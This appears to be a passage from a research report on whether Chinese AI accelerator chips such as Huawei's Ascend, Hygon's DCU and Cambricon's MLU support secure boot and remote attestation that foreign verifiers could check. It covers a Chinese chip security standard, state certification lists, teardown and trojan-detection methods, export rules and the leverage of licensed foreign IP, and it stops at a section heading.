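Cambricon helped draft the *Technical Specification for Security of Artificial Intelligence Acceleration Chips in Data Centers*, which sets out what a secure accelerator should contain. The Cybersecurity Association of China published it in November 2025, and it took effect on 28 May 2026. Huawei, Enflame, Iluvatar CoreX and T-Head also helped draft it, but Hygon, Moore Threads, MetaX, Biren and Baidu's chip business, Kunlunxin, did not.

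The specification is a group standard, a type that Chinese companies adopt voluntarily. It separates requirements, which a chip must meet to comply, from recommendations, which don't count towards compliance. The main ones for attestation are these:

| Function | Status | How a laboratory tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Unique identifier | Required | Reads the maker's evidence or queries the chip |
| A way to close debug ports | Required | Reviews the design and checks that closing them works |
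| Check on firmware updates | Required | Alters the firmware and tries to install it |
| Rollback protection | Required | Tries to install a lower version |
| Protected key storage on the chip | Required | Tries to read or change the keys |
| Secure boot | Recommended | Alters the firmware and tries to start the chip |
| Identity certificate from a hardware root of trust | Recommended | Requests the certificate chain and checks it |
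| Root key protected by hardware | Recommended | Encrypts data and checks that another device can't decrypt it |
| TEE | Recommended | Tries to read its memory through the operating system, the hypervisor or physical probes |

The requirements would help with rollback and debug access, but a verifier would need much more for attestation. A plain serial number, like the Die ID on Huawei's Atlas 300I card, would satisfy the rule on identifiers. The debug rule requires only a way to close the ports, so a compliant chip could still ship with them open, as long as using them requires authentication.

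Even a chip that followed every recommendation in the standard might be unable to attest its firmware. The identity certificate would let it prove which chip it is, but the standard doesn't ask for a signed report of measurements. The secure-boot clause also lets a chip raise an alarm instead of stopping when a check fails, although the matching test expects a chip with altered firmware not to start normally.

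The recommended physical tests are more demanding. A laboratory looks for leaked keys in at least 100,000 samples of the chip's power use or radio emissions. It also makes at least 10,000 attempts to bypass secure boot by disturbing the voltage, clock frequency or temperature. The maker must supply precise trigger signals so that the laboratory knows when to measure or attack. A foreign government would learn a good deal from a pass, but makers can skip these tests and still comply.

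The split between the two groups is weak evidence about the drafters' own chips. Companies seldom write a rule that their current products would fail, so at least one drafter's chips may have lacked secure boot or a hardware root key. Huawei, which claims both for Ascend, presumably didn't need the exemption. But the drafters could also have made these functions optional to spare smaller companies the cost, and the text doesn't give a reason.

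Huawei's 2024 support note described a way to return an Ascend product to older firmware. If that method still works, the product would seem to fail the test for rollback protection.

### The state's list of approved chips

Information about the other seven makers is easier to find in government announcements than in technical documents. On 26 May 2026, two state evaluation centres published their first security and reliability results for AI chips. The makers that passed were Huawei's chip unit HiSilicon, T-Head, Biren, Hygon, Iluvatar CoreX, MetaX and Moore Threads, according to MLex's *Huawei, Alibaba AI chips clear China security assessment* (2026). They had nine chips on the list, all at "Level I", according to Digitimes' *China clears 9 domestic AI chips for state procurement* (2026).

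*Nine Domestic AI Chips Earn Top‑Tier Security Certification* (Architects' Tech Alliance, 2026), a secondary account, lists the certified models, including Hygon's DCU-3G, Moore Threads' PH100, MetaX's MXC600, and T-Head's M530 and M890. It identifies Huawei's chips only as "Ascend 310" and "Ascend 910", and the latter could refer to several generations of chip.

This list is meant to guide state purchasing, and Architects' Tech Alliance says the certificate guarantees compliance with data-security rules and Chinese control of the supply chain. A chip could meet both conditions without being able to sign a report about itself. A foreign verifier can't tell from the grade alone whether a chip has secure boot, a TEE or a unique key.

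Absence from the list is just as hard to interpret. *China Debuts First AI Chip Security List* (Li, 2026) notes that Cambricon and Kunlunxin are missing, and Enflame is missing too. But makers can choose whether to submit a chip, according to an anonymous source cited by Tom's Hardware. The previous December, Beijing had also added AI processors from only two makers to a separate procurement list, and Cambricon was one of them.

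### The makers compared

In this table, "documented" means that the maker has published enough for an outsider to follow how the function works. It doesn't mean that the function is on by default or that anyone has confirmed it. The table doesn't count Huawei's research prototype.

| Maker and product | Root of trust | Secure boot | TEE | Attestation report | Published verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
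| Huawei Ascend | Claimed without detail | Claimed without detail | Claimed without detail | Claimed without detail | Nothing found |
| Hygon DCU | Claimed without detail | Nothing found | Claimed without detail | Documented | Documented |
| Cambricon MLU | Nothing found | Nothing found | Nothing found | Nothing found | Nothing found |
| Moore Threads | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
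| MetaX | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Biren | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Enflame | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Iluvatar CoreX | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Kunlunxin | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
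| T-Head | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

"Not checked" marks an entry written without searching that maker's manuals, prospectus and driver code. It is not evidence about the chip, and some of these makers may well document more than Cambricon does.

### How much does silence prove?

Cambricon's silence about security functions has at least three possible explanations. The company may describe them only to customers, which would fit its handling of the MLU220 software. The chips may have security functions that Cambricon doesn't offer to anyone, or they may have none.

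A chip could plausibly contain an unused security function. Graphcore's experimental confidential-computing hardware, for example, also needed suitable compiler and runtime software, according to *Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs* (2022). Without that software, the circuits would have given a buyer no protection.

A maker can also leave functions off on purpose. *Chip function configuration, certificate generation method, related device, medium, and program* (Feng, Ying and Liu, 2026), a Hygon patent application, describes a chip that turns individual functions on or off when it receives a certificate that Hygon has signed for that particular chip. Hygon's engineers worked out this scheme, but the application doesn't show that any Hygon chip uses it.

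How much silence should change a verifier's mind depends on how often makers document what they have. Let p be the verifier's initial estimate that a chip has secure boot, and d the chance that a maker with secure boot would describe it in public. After a thorough search finds nothing, the estimate becomes

p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

Suppose that p is 50%. If only one maker in five would publish a description, d is 20% and the estimate falls to 44%, so the verifier has learned very little from the search. If nine in ten would publish one, the estimate falls to 9%. These numbers are illustrative, but Cambricon's restrictions on its software suggest that d is low for Cambricon. A hurried search should lower the estimate even less.

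The last column of the table differs from the others because a foreign verifier can't use a root certificate or report format that it can't obtain, whereas secure boot works whether or not outsiders know about it. If Cambricon shares the certificate and format only with Chinese customers, its chips are for now no more useful to that verifier than chips without attestation. As with Ascend, publishing them would be enough to fix this.

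### Traces that would settle the question

Firmware files are a good place to start. A signature attached to the firmware shows that the maker signs it, but not that the chip checks the signature. A laboratory could test this by changing one byte of the firmware and trying to install it. If the installation is refused, something checks updates, though it might be a program on the host. The laboratory could then write the altered firmware directly to the card's storage and restart the card. If unaltered firmware written the same way starts and the altered version doesn't, the card itself is probably checking.

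If the altered firmware starts normally, the card isn't enforcing secure boot, but the test can't show whether the function is missing or switched off. A fuse description like the one for the X5, or a maker's tool that reads the fuse settings, could show which.

Driver code is more useful for learning about attestation. If the driver for an MLU card contains a call that fetches a signed report, like the one for a DCU, or a call that fetches a device certificate, that would be strong evidence that Cambricon had at least planned attestation. Getting a signed reply from the call on a real card would show that the function works, while an "unsupported" error could mean that it is turned off, needs a licence or is missing from that model. If the driver has no such call, customers probably can't use attestation unless Cambricon supplies a separate tool.

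Security advisories can reveal functions that manuals leave out. If a maker announces a fix for a secure boot bypass, it has built secure boot and probably uses it in at least some products. The Chinese accelerator standard may lead to more advisories, since it requires makers to have a process for handling vulnerabilities. It also bars firmware with serious flaws that have been listed in public databases for more than six months. But it doesn't require makers to publish their fixes.

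A laboratory's findings will apply first to the card and firmware it tested. Cambricon reserves the right in its MLU370-M8 manual to change its products without notice, so a verifier would need to repeat the tests on later batches.

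## How far can outsiders check the makers' claims?

A verifier that doubts a maker's documents can examine the chips, using methods that range from opening a package to attacking a running accelerator. With each method, the verifier can check only part of what the maker claims.

### Opening the package

In a package teardown, a laboratory removes a chip's casing, reads the markings inside and identifies each die, the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. TechInsights, a research firm in Ottawa, did this with several samples of Huawei's 910C. It concluded that Taiwan's TSMC had made the processor dies and Samsung and SK Hynix had supplied an older generation of high-bandwidth memory, according to Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025).

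These findings matter for export controls, but a verifier learns almost nothing from them about the root of trust. TrendForce, a market research firm, reports that sources of the think tank CSIS estimate TSMC made over 2 million dies for the 910B, enough for 1 million 910Cs. That implies two dies in each 910C, which raises the question of whether each die has its own root of trust or one attests for the other. The markings can't show which.

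TechInsights directs subscribers to its own platform for 910C material, so it may know more than it has announced. Its findings apply only to the samples it opened. Huawei could sell other 910Cs with dies from a different foundry, and the newer 950PR would need its own teardown.

### Imaging the die

A photograph of a bare die can show the large repeating blocks, such as the AI Cores and the memory interfaces. The security module is likely to be small and unlabelled, so an analyst might only be able to guess its position. The photograph doesn't show what the eFuses contain, whether the factory kept a copy of a key, or whether debug access is closed.

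In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested whether a laboratory could find hardware trojans (hidden malicious changes to a circuit) by comparing electron microscope images of chips with their design files. They used four chips that Moos had designed. Nobody could add circuits to finished chips, so Moos altered the design files instead, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*. He made ten changes per chip, and the colleagues who searched didn't know where the changes were.

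The search worked as follows.

1. The researchers milled and etched away the back of the chip to expose its lowest layer. This layer contains the standard cells, small ready-made circuits that perform logical operations.
2. An electron microscope took several thousand images, which software stitched together.
3. A program read the position and type of every cell from the design file and lined them up with the images.
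4. Where the design had only a filler cell, which does no work, the program looked for the vertical connections found in working cells. Finding them suggested an added cell.
5. Elsewhere, it compared each cell with a reference image of the same type. A mismatch suggested that someone had replaced the cell.

| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells examined | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
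| Area | 2.09 mm² | 1.85 mm² | 1.05 mm² | 0.96 mm² |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Microscope time | 34 hours | 23 hours | 53 hours | 36 hours |

Puschner and colleagues found 37 of the 40 changes, and all three misses were replaced cells on the 28-nanometre chip. The false alarms add up to 517, although the university's announcement gives 500. Dust or debris caused 161 of them. The researchers expect better microscopes and software to improve the results.

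Scaling the method up to an accelerator would be hard. At the speed of the 28-nanometre test, one microscope would need about two and a half years to image a die of 600 square millimetres. At the test's false-alarm rate, a chip with a billion cells would produce about 245,000 false alarms. The die size and cell count are illustrative. The finer circuits of current accelerators would also be harder to image. A laboratory could limit its examination to the security module, but it would then miss changes elsewhere on the chip.

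The examination also destroys the chip, so a verifier can check only samples. If a factory had altered a fraction f of its chips, the chance of catching at least one in n samples would be

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of chips were altered, a laboratory that never misses a change would have to destroy about 300 to have a 95% chance of finding an altered one. If the factory had altered every chip, destroying one would be enough.

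The bigger obstacle is that the program requires the design files that specify which cell belongs in each position, so Huawei would have to give a foreign laboratory the full layout of its chip. The laboratory could instead compare two Ascend chips with each other, but they would match if both had the same trojan.

Even with the design files, the comparison shows only whether the factory built the chip as designed. Puschner and colleagues assume an honest designer and an attacker in the factory or in transit. A back door that Huawei put in the design would appear in both the file and the chip, so the comparison would miss it. The method would therefore be more useful to Huawei for checking TSMC's work than to a foreign government that wants to check Huawei.

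### Reading the firmware

Firmware analysis is much cheaper. A researcher downloads an update, or copies the contents of the card's flash memory, and works out what the code does. The analysis can reveal which signatures the code checks, whether it rejects old versions and which debugging commands it accepts, but it doesn't prove that a particular chip runs that code. Researchers have published such studies of Huawei's phones and network equipment, but their findings apply to Ascend only where the products share code.

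Encryption may keep outsiders from reading the code that matters most. In a security target for its hardware security module (HSM) firmware, Huawei (2023) describes storing the code encrypted in external flash. A bootloader decrypts it and checks its signature at each start, so anyone who copies the flash gets only ciphertext. The first boot code, BSBC, is in read-only memory inside the HSM, so an ordinary firmware update wouldn't contain it. If Ascend uses the same arrangement, outsiders would have to break into the chip or get Huawei's cooperation to read this code.

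### What the certificate registers show

Evaluators who have the maker's cooperation can read code that other outsiders can't. Huawei's white paper claims Common Criteria certificates for four pieces of code but doesn't give versions or certificate numbers. Most of these details are in public registers, and all four certificates come from the Dutch scheme.

| Code | Version | Level | Date | Laboratory |
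|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSBC, the first boot code | 2.0 | EAL5+ | February 2022 | SGS Brightsight |
| BaseBIOS, the second boot code | 2.0 | EAL5+ | January 2023 | SGS Brightsight |
| HSM management firmware | 2.0 | EAL4+ | November 2023 | SGS Brightsight |
| iBMC, the server management software | 3.03.00.21 | EAL4+ | November 2022 | UL |

Huawei's claim is therefore well founded for the code itself. It is less certain that the claim applies to Ascend, because neither of the reports on the boot code names an Ascend chip. The laboratory that evaluated BSBC used a multi-core processor "designed for the communications field" (Kvassnes 2022, *Certification Report Huawei BSBC 2.0*). The code is meant for Huawei's whole range of HSMs, so Ascend may well contain it, but a verifier would have to confirm that. The verifier would also have to confirm the version, because an Ascend chip could contain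 either BSBC 2.0 or the older version 1.5, for which Kvassnes cites a 2020 certification report.

The evaluators reviewed the source code of BSBC, the boot code, repeated some of Huawei's tests and found no exploitable weakness. Their own attack testing took one week and consisted of a single software attack. They didn't try to disturb the chip's power supply or read secrets from its emissions, because Huawei doesn't claim that BSBC resists such attacks. The "plus" in EAL5+ includes the most demanding grade of vulnerability analysis, so a reader who sees only that rating could easily overestimate what the evaluators tried.

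BaseBIOS also got one week of software tests. *Certification Report Huawei BaseBIOS 2.0* (Kvassnes, 2023) lists a rollback check among BaseBIOS's functions. This is better evidence on the fourth condition than Huawei's Kunpeng manuals provide. The check doesn't necessarily contradict the support note on returning an Ascend product to older firmware, since such checks usually block only versions below a stored minimum. Kvassnes also warns that some permitted key sizes are too small to stop the strongest attackers.

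TrustCB's *Certificate* for the HSM firmware runs until November 2028. It is the most relevant of the four certificates because the firmware performs remote attestation. According to Huawei's security target, the HSM measures the device at start-up and during operation, then signs the results. Software on the host processor sends them to a remote server, which evaluates them. The HSM can also report the identities of the chip, the board and the whole device. Huawei's white paper on Ascend gives much less detail about how a report is produced.

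However, the security target assumes that the chip is in network equipment such as a firewall or router, and that nobody unauthorised can touch it. Huawei added this assumption in January 2023, during the evaluation. The fifth condition instead requires protection against an owner who has the chip in hand.

Huawei also assumes that the HSM's hardware has its own EAL4+ certificate and withstands physical attacks. The white paper claims a certificate for the HSM's firmware but not for its hardware. Huawei further assumes that the host's BIOS, its TEE operating system and the HSM driver are trustworthy.

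The evaluation also excludes key provisioning. It covers the firmware's design, development and delivery, but on Huawei's timetable the keys and certificates are installed later, when the HSM goes onto a board. The evaluation certificate therefore can't show whether Huawei keeps copies of the keys.

TÜV Rheinland Nederland's *Certification Report Huawei Server intelligent Baseboard Management Controller iBMC version 3.03.00.21* names UL in Leiden as the laboratory that evaluated this server-management software. sec-certs' *Huawei Server intelligent Baseboard Management Controller iBMC version 3.03.00.21* now lists the certificate as archived, with an end date of 27 March 2026 instead of November 2027. The earlier end date alone isn't evidence of a flaw, because a maker may have moved to a newer version.

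A certificate also carries less official weight outside Europe. Under the international recognition agreement, other countries accept results only up to EAL2, except for some specialised products. The main European agreement covers results up to EAL4, and higher for certain types of product. The full test reports are confidential, so a government that wanted more than the summary would have to ask Huawei for access or commission its own evaluation.

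### Following the advisories

A vulnerability advisory is a notice that a product has a security flaw, usually with the affected versions and a fix. A verifier mainly uses it to decide which firmware versions to refuse. This is much harder if the chip doesn't report its version, as with a Hygon DCU.

Huawei could fix a flaw in the HSM firmware with an update, but it can't rewrite BSBC in chips it has already sold. If a flaw in BSBC let attackers load their own code, a verifier might have to reject every chip with that version. The verifier should therefore search advisories for the names of the boot code as well as for "Ascend", since a notice about a router could concern code that an accelerator shares.

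A short list of advisories doesn't show that a product is sound, since perhaps nobody has looked for flaws.

### Testing a working chip

A laboratory with a working accelerator can test its behaviour directly by requesting reports, looking for open debug ports and trying to start altered firmware. It can also try the physical attacks that the BSBC evaluation left out, on an Ascend chip instead of a communications processor. If a brief voltage disturbance makes the chip accept unsigned code, the laboratory has shown that the root of trust fails against an owner with similar equipment. Thousands of failed attempts would be good but incomplete evidence that the chip can resist such an owner.

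Testing can't rule out a back door. Suppose a chip outputs its signing key to anyone who sends a secret 128-bit command. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible commands, and a laboratory testing a billion per second would need around 10²² years to try them all. Testing the chip also can't show whether its maker has a copy of the key.

### US rules on obtaining Ascend chips

A laboratory also has to consider US export law before it buys an Ascend chip. On 13 May 2025, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warned that using advanced Chinese AI chips could break that law, even outside the United States. BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) lists the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D as examples. GP10 bars anyone who knows of an export violation connected with an item from buying, storing, transporting, using or servicing it.

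BIS reasons that Chinese companies probably designed these chips with US software, or had them made on equipment based on US technology. The designer would then have needed a licence to send its files to the factory, and the factory would have needed one to send back the chips. Lichtenbaum (2025), in *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use*, reads the guidance as notice to companies everywhere that licence violations are likely. Penalties include fines, imprisonment and loss of export privileges.

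The guidance makes an exception for testing. BIS says it won't pursue anyone who obtains a chip "solely for the purpose of technical analysis or evaluation" to determine what an individual chip can do. It gives destructive testing as an example, so teardowns and die imaging fit easily. Security tests on one accelerator probably qualify too, if a working root of trust counts as a technical capability. The exception is less likely to cover a laboratory that buys a whole cluster or uses the chip for ordinary work after the tests.

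BIS doesn't discuss a verifier that never obtains an Ascend chip and only checks reports from one in China. Such a verifier doesn't buy or store the chip, but it would need legal advice on whether its part in the exchange counts as using or servicing it. BIS's list of examples predates the 950PR, and BIS says the list is incomplete and will be updated, so a laboratory should check the current rules before buying any Ascend model.

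## Does licensed foreign IP give foreigners a say over security?

Chip companies rarely design every circuit themselves. They license ready-made designs, called IP cores, and combine them with their own. If a Chinese accelerator contains a foreign IP core, the licensor or its government might be able to insist on a security function that a foreign verifier could rely on. This argument for leverage needs four premises:

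1. Chinese accelerators contain foreign designs.
2. Attestation depends on those designs.
3. The licensor can attach conditions to them.
4. The conditions still hold in the finished chip.

The evidence for the first premise is good, but the case gets weaker further down the list.

### What a licence delivers

| Item | What the buyer receives | What the licensor can later withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction set | The right to design its own processors that understand a given set of commands, and tests to check that they do | Later versions of the instruction set, and help with the tests |
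| Finished processor core | A complete processor design | Newer cores and corrections |
| Interface block, such as PCIe or a controller for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) | Control logic and the analogue circuits that send and receive signals | A version for another factory's process |
| Security block | A root of trust or cryptographic engine, often with firmware and tools for installing keys | Firmware updates and newer tools |

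Licensors usually deliver the logic as source code in a hardware description language. The buyer's engineers fit it into the rest of the chip, and software turns the whole design into a layout. The analogue part of an interface block, called the PHY, generally comes as a finished layout for one manufacturing process. A PHY made for a TSMC process won't work on a process from SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, so a company that switches manufacturers needs a new PHY.

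The licensor normally has no connection to the finished chip. An accelerator doesn't contact the licensor when it starts, so the licensor can't switch off a licensed block in a chip that somebody already owns.

### Foreign designs in Ascend and MetaX chips

The British company Arm licenses the instruction set that Huawei's general-purpose processors use. RCR Wireless News' *Arm to continue supplying Huawei with mobile chip designs* lists the Ascend 910 among the chips built on Arm's architecture. According to Dhar and colleagues, the control CPU and AI CPUs in the 910A are Huawei's Taishan cores with an "ARM A73 profile", which could mean either that Huawei designed the cores from Arm's specification or that it adapted the Cortex-A73, a finished Arm core. The AI Cores use Huawei's own DaVinci architecture.

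MetaX describes a different dependence in its draft prospectus of June 2025. It says that its main C-series accelerators use its own GPU designs, instruction set and architecture, but that the main ultimate suppliers of its HBM, its design software and some of its interface IP are foreign. MetaX warns that some suppliers' products would be hard to replace quickly at the same quality, and that losing them could threaten its operations.

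MetaX's purchase figures cover only physical inputs and processing, so they don't show how much it spends on this IP. The company spent 1.09 billion yuan on those inputs and processing in 2024, including 37% on wafers and 31% on HBM. No IP licensor appears among the five largest suppliers listed for any period between 2022 and March 2025. MetaX says it developed its interface-handling module and memory controller itself, so the foreign IP may be largely PHYs. Other makers may depend more or less on foreign designs.

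The best-known foreign sellers of interface blocks are Synopsys and Cadence, both American, and London-based Alphawave. Qualcomm agreed to buy Alphawave in 2025, which would put a third major supplier under American ownership. Chinese suppliers include VeriSilicon, Innosilicon and Akrostar. MetaX also licenses IP, since its accounting policies include a rule for revenue from selling its GPU IP.

### Which of these designs does attestation need?

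An accelerator can sign an attestation report without a foreign PCIe or HBM block. Those blocks matter more for protecting data, because a PCIe controller can encrypt traffic between the accelerator and the host, and a memory controller can encrypt what it writes to HBM. Without that encryption, someone with physical access might read data as it enters or leaves the chip.

Arm's instruction set is closer to the root of trust. The 910A's Arm-based cores start the chip and, in the confidential-computing prototype, protect its memory and encrypt data. But hashing firmware and changing memory mappings are ordinary tasks that a processor with another instruction set could do. Switching to one would require rewriting firmware, but attestation would work on the same principle.

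The hardware security module matters more because it holds the signing key. No foreign licensor has a claim on the module if Huawei designed it, but if Huawei licensed it, at least one outside company knows how it works. Rambus and Synopsys sell complete roots of trust, Arm sells security subsystems, and Arm China has its own line of security blocks called Shanhai. Chipmakers rarely say publicly whose security block they use, so a verifier would usually have to ask.

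MetaX's prospectus lists 14 core technologies, including one that divides a GPU among up to eight users and isolates them from one another. None is a root of trust, secure boot or attestation. MetaX may get a security block from a supplier, have its own but not consider it a core technology, or have none.

Kunpeng host processors depend more specifically on Arm, because Huawei bases their confidential computing on Arm's TrustZone and Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA). Both are mainly published specifications, and a company with an architecture licence can design its own circuits to match. Huawei's CCA Kit speeds up China's SM cryptographic algorithms inside confidential virtual machines. So Arm defines the structure of the protected area, but Huawei can choose the cryptography and, as the manufacturer, install the keys.

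### Arm's dealings with Huawei and Alibaba

Arm's history in China is the best test of the third premise. A licensor's power depends partly on how long its licences last. Arm (2016) announced a multiyear licence for its Armv8-A architecture to Huaxintong, a joint venture between Guizhou province and a Qualcomm subsidiary. Such a licence eventually needs renewal, but Huawei's rotating chairman, Guo Ping, told Fudzilla that his company had a "perpetual" one.

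Arm nevertheless stopped working with Huawei in May 2019, when the United States put Huawei on its Entity List. US export law can apply to American technology even when a foreign company sells it, and Arm had offices in five US states. Huawei had said losing Arm's designs would be "an insurmountable obstacle", according to Fudzilla. Later that year Arm reviewed Armv8-A and its successor and concluded that both were of British origin. An Arm spokeswoman quoted by RCR Wireless News said the company could support Huawei's chip unit with both.

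The successor, Armv9, came out in 2021. TechNode's *What the new Arm v9 architecture means for China* (2021) noted that Huawei and Phytium, another Chinese licensee, were absent from the announcement, and asked whether they could still license it. Caixin's *Arm Says Its Latest Chip Architecture Could Be Made Available to Huawei* (2021) reported Arm's statement that US restrictions didn't cover Armv9 and that it could license the architecture to Huawei. Maurice Klaehne, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, cites Arm China's marketing director as confirming Huawei's future access to Armv9. These statements show that Arm was willing to license Armv9 to Huawei, but not that Huawei signed a licence. Huawei's use of CCA, which Arm introduced with Armv9, suggests that it has the rights it needs, although Huawei hasn't published the terms.

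In December 2022 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba couldn't buy finished cores from the Neoverse V series, Arm's fastest for servers. Arm had concluded that the US and British governments wouldn't approve the export because the cores performed too well, according to a Reuters account of the story carried by Rappler. Tom's Hardware's *China's Access to Arm's Advanced Chip Designs Limited by U.S. Export Controls* identifies the affected cores as the V1 and V2. It also cites the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which dozens of countries coordinate export controls on arms and on technology with both civilian and military uses.

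Governments can therefore block a licence. But the decisions about Huawei depended on where the technology came from, and the decision about Alibaba depended on speed. Arm offered neither company access in return for a security feature.

Arm would also have to enforce any condition through Arm China, the joint venture that sells its licences in China. Chinese-led investors have held a majority of the venture since 2018. Arm tried to remove the venture's chief executive in 2020, but he stayed until 2022, in part because he held the official seal needed to act for the company. Given that delay, Arm would probably struggle to police how Arm China's customers alter a circuit.

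### Refusing, withholding and requiring

A licensor's refusal to license future versions does not affect existing chips or existing rights. MetaX says a chip usually takes two to three years from design to mass production. If a licensor refused to license a new interface block in October 2026, the effect on products would mostly appear between late 2028 and late 2029. In the meantime, the buyer could look for another supplier or keep using the older block. An older security block might be adequate for a verifier.

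Withholding support can hurt sooner, because engineers often need a licensor's help when the first samples of a chip come back from the factory and a high-speed link doesn't work. The US guidance of May 2025 on Ascend chips gives licensors a reason to refuse such help, because the rule behind it also covers servicing. Without support for a PCIe block, an accelerator may be slower or come out later. If a security block loses support, a known vulnerability may go unfixed, which makes the chip's reports less reliable. A government that wanted trustworthy attestation would therefore undermine its own goal by cutting off support for security blocks.

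Only the third kind of pressure would give a verifier anything useful. The licensor could build an attestation function into every copy of a block and require its use in the contract. A government could likewise grant an export licence only for the version with that function. The United States has put conditions on exports of finished chips. In January 2026, BIS began to consider licences for Nvidia's H200 and similar accelerators case by case, with independent testing in the United States among the requirements. A laboratory can test a finished chip before export, but an IP block is exported as a file before the chip that will contain it exists.

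Another recent rule would widen the power to refuse. In September 2025 BIS extended the Entity List to companies at least 50% owned by listed firms. It suspended the rule that November, after a trade truce with China, and the suspension is due to last until 9 November 2026. If the rule returned, a licensor would need permission to supply technology under US jurisdiction to many unlisted subsidiaries. The rule still wouldn't give the licensor control over the security design of a chip that used the technology it was allowed to supply.

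### Can the buyer take the feature out again?

If an American company licensed a root of trust to a Chinese chipmaker on condition that it sign reports for foreign verifiers, the chipmaker could defeat the condition at several points.

If the block arrives as source code, the chipmaker's engineers can delete the function or change what it signs. Some licensors encrypt or scramble the code to make this harder. A finished layout would be harder still to alter, but the root of trust would still receive firmware and hashes over wires that the chipmaker designs. If those wires always deliver the hash of approved firmware, even when the chip runs other firmware, an unaltered block will sign a false report.

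The chipmaker could also leave the block intact and disable the function with an eFuse, or keep the function on and copy the signing keys when the factory installs them.

The licensor could terminate the contract if it discovered any of this, but it would struggle to do so because it would have to open chips and compare them with a layout that the chipmaker controls. Termination wouldn't change the chips already sold, and Beijing could order the chipmaker not to honour the condition.

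A licensor may keep little control over a design, as Hygon's case shows. After US restrictions cut off further transfers from AMD, Hygon kept developing the design it already had, and its confidential-computing scheme now uses China's own algorithms. AMD's licence may have limited such changes, but Hygon could still use the design.

A required feature is likely to survive only if the chipmaker wants to keep it. A Chinese company that hoped to sell accelerators in Europe, for instance, might value a certificate from a licensor that European customers trust. It would then have a commercial reason to leave the root of trust unchanged and let the licensor audit key installation. That arrangement could help a verifier, but it gives the licensor no power over a company that sells only in China.

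### What happened when access stopped

Huawei's break with Arm in 2019 lasted only months, so it doesn't show how the company would have coped with a permanent one. Huawei's virtCCA, a TrustZone-based substitute for CCA, is a better guide to the speed of replacement. It appeared about two years after CCA. Export rules may not have prompted it, but it shows that a determined licensee can build a substitute for a missing security feature from parts it already has.

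Interface blocks are harder to replace in software because a PHY has to work at very high speed on a particular manufacturing process, so moving to a new factory generally means new PHYs. Moore Threads faced a related problem after the US put it on the Entity List in October 2023 and it lost access to TSMC for high-performance chips. The company said in its prospectus that it had to find new suppliers, which could raise costs and slow research, according to Global Neighbours' *Chinese Chipmaker Moore Threads Gets Fast Track Approval to $1.1 Billion IPO*. Its revenue still rose from 45.8 million yuan in 2022 to 432 million in 2024, though older designs and existing stock may have helped.

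The United States restricted exports of chip design software to China from late May until early July 2025. Synopsys, which sells both software and IP, later told investors that the restrictions had disrupted new chip designs in China. Five weeks was too short to test whether Chinese suppliers could take over, but the restrictions gave potential customers a reason to try them.

MetaX was already moving in that direction. It began mass production of its C500 accelerator in February 2024, and that series brought in 98% of its main business revenue in the first quarter of 2025. By June 2025 its successor, the C600, was in trial production with what MetaX calls a domestic supply chain. The company budgeted 1.37 billion yuan for the C600 generation and 2.04 billion for the next, which is also meant to use Chinese suppliers. MetaX doesn't specify whether "domestic" includes the interface IP or only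 manufacturing and memory. If it includes the IP, MetaX will have removed this dependence within one product generation.

Physical parts have been a tighter constraint than licensed IP. MetaX reports that US policy limits its access to advanced manufacturing and HBM, but reports no current limit on interface IP. It built up stocks in 2024 to protect its supply, and its prepayments reached 1.11 billion yuan by March 2025. Each accelerator uses up HBM, whereas a design can be reused in any number of chips if the licence allows it. Export controls are therefore likely to affect how many accelerators China can make more than which security functions it puts in them.

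### A design that both sides know

Foreign IP could still help a verifier by making a chip easier to inspect. A laboratory that had licensed the same root of trust would have its source code, its manual and the tests that a working copy should pass. It would also know which debugging commands to try and which published flaws to look for. If the chipmaker had designed the root of trust in secret, the laboratory would have to work all of this out by studying the chip.

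A finished layout could also serve as the reference that Puschner and colleagues' imaging method needs. A foreign laboratory has no such layout for a whole Ascend chip, but a licensor could supply one for its own block. This works only if the licensor delivered a finished layout for the factory's process. If the Chinese company produced its own layout from source code, the cells would be in different places than in the licensor's layout, even if the design was unaltered.

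Even a perfect match would show only that the root of trust is the familiar design, not that the surrounding circuits send it correct hashes. To make the comparison, the licensor would also have to break or renegotiate the confidentiality terms under which it normally supplies designs, and the chipmaker would have to identify where the block is on the chip.

Shared specifications also help outsiders check a chip's security, even if Arm has no hold over Huawei. Because Arm publishes how CCA should behave, outsiders can test a Kunpeng 950 against a public document and adapt tools written for other Arm processors. They couldn't do this with a wholly private Huawei design unless Huawei published an equivalent specification.

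Restricting these designs may therefore slow a Chinese maker, but it also encourages the company to replace a familiar block with one that foreign laboratories have never seen. Root-of-trust designs add little computing power, so a government that cares about verification has a good reason to let Chinese makers keep using those that its own laboratories can study.

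## What do foreign design tools change, and who fears hardware trojans?

An IP licensor supplies one block of a chip, but EDA tools, the software for designing and checking chips, process the whole chip, including the root of trust. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens together hold more than 70% of China's EDA market, according to MLex's *US lifts China export curbs on Synopsys, Siemens, Cadence software* (2025). Synopsys and Cadence are American, and Siemens is a German company with an American EDA subsidiary. Chinese officials therefore have reason to ask whether foreign software could be used to hide something in a Chinese chip. A foreign verifier might hope to use the same software to put a trustworthy root of trust in the chip, or to confirm that one exists.

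### From written design to mask

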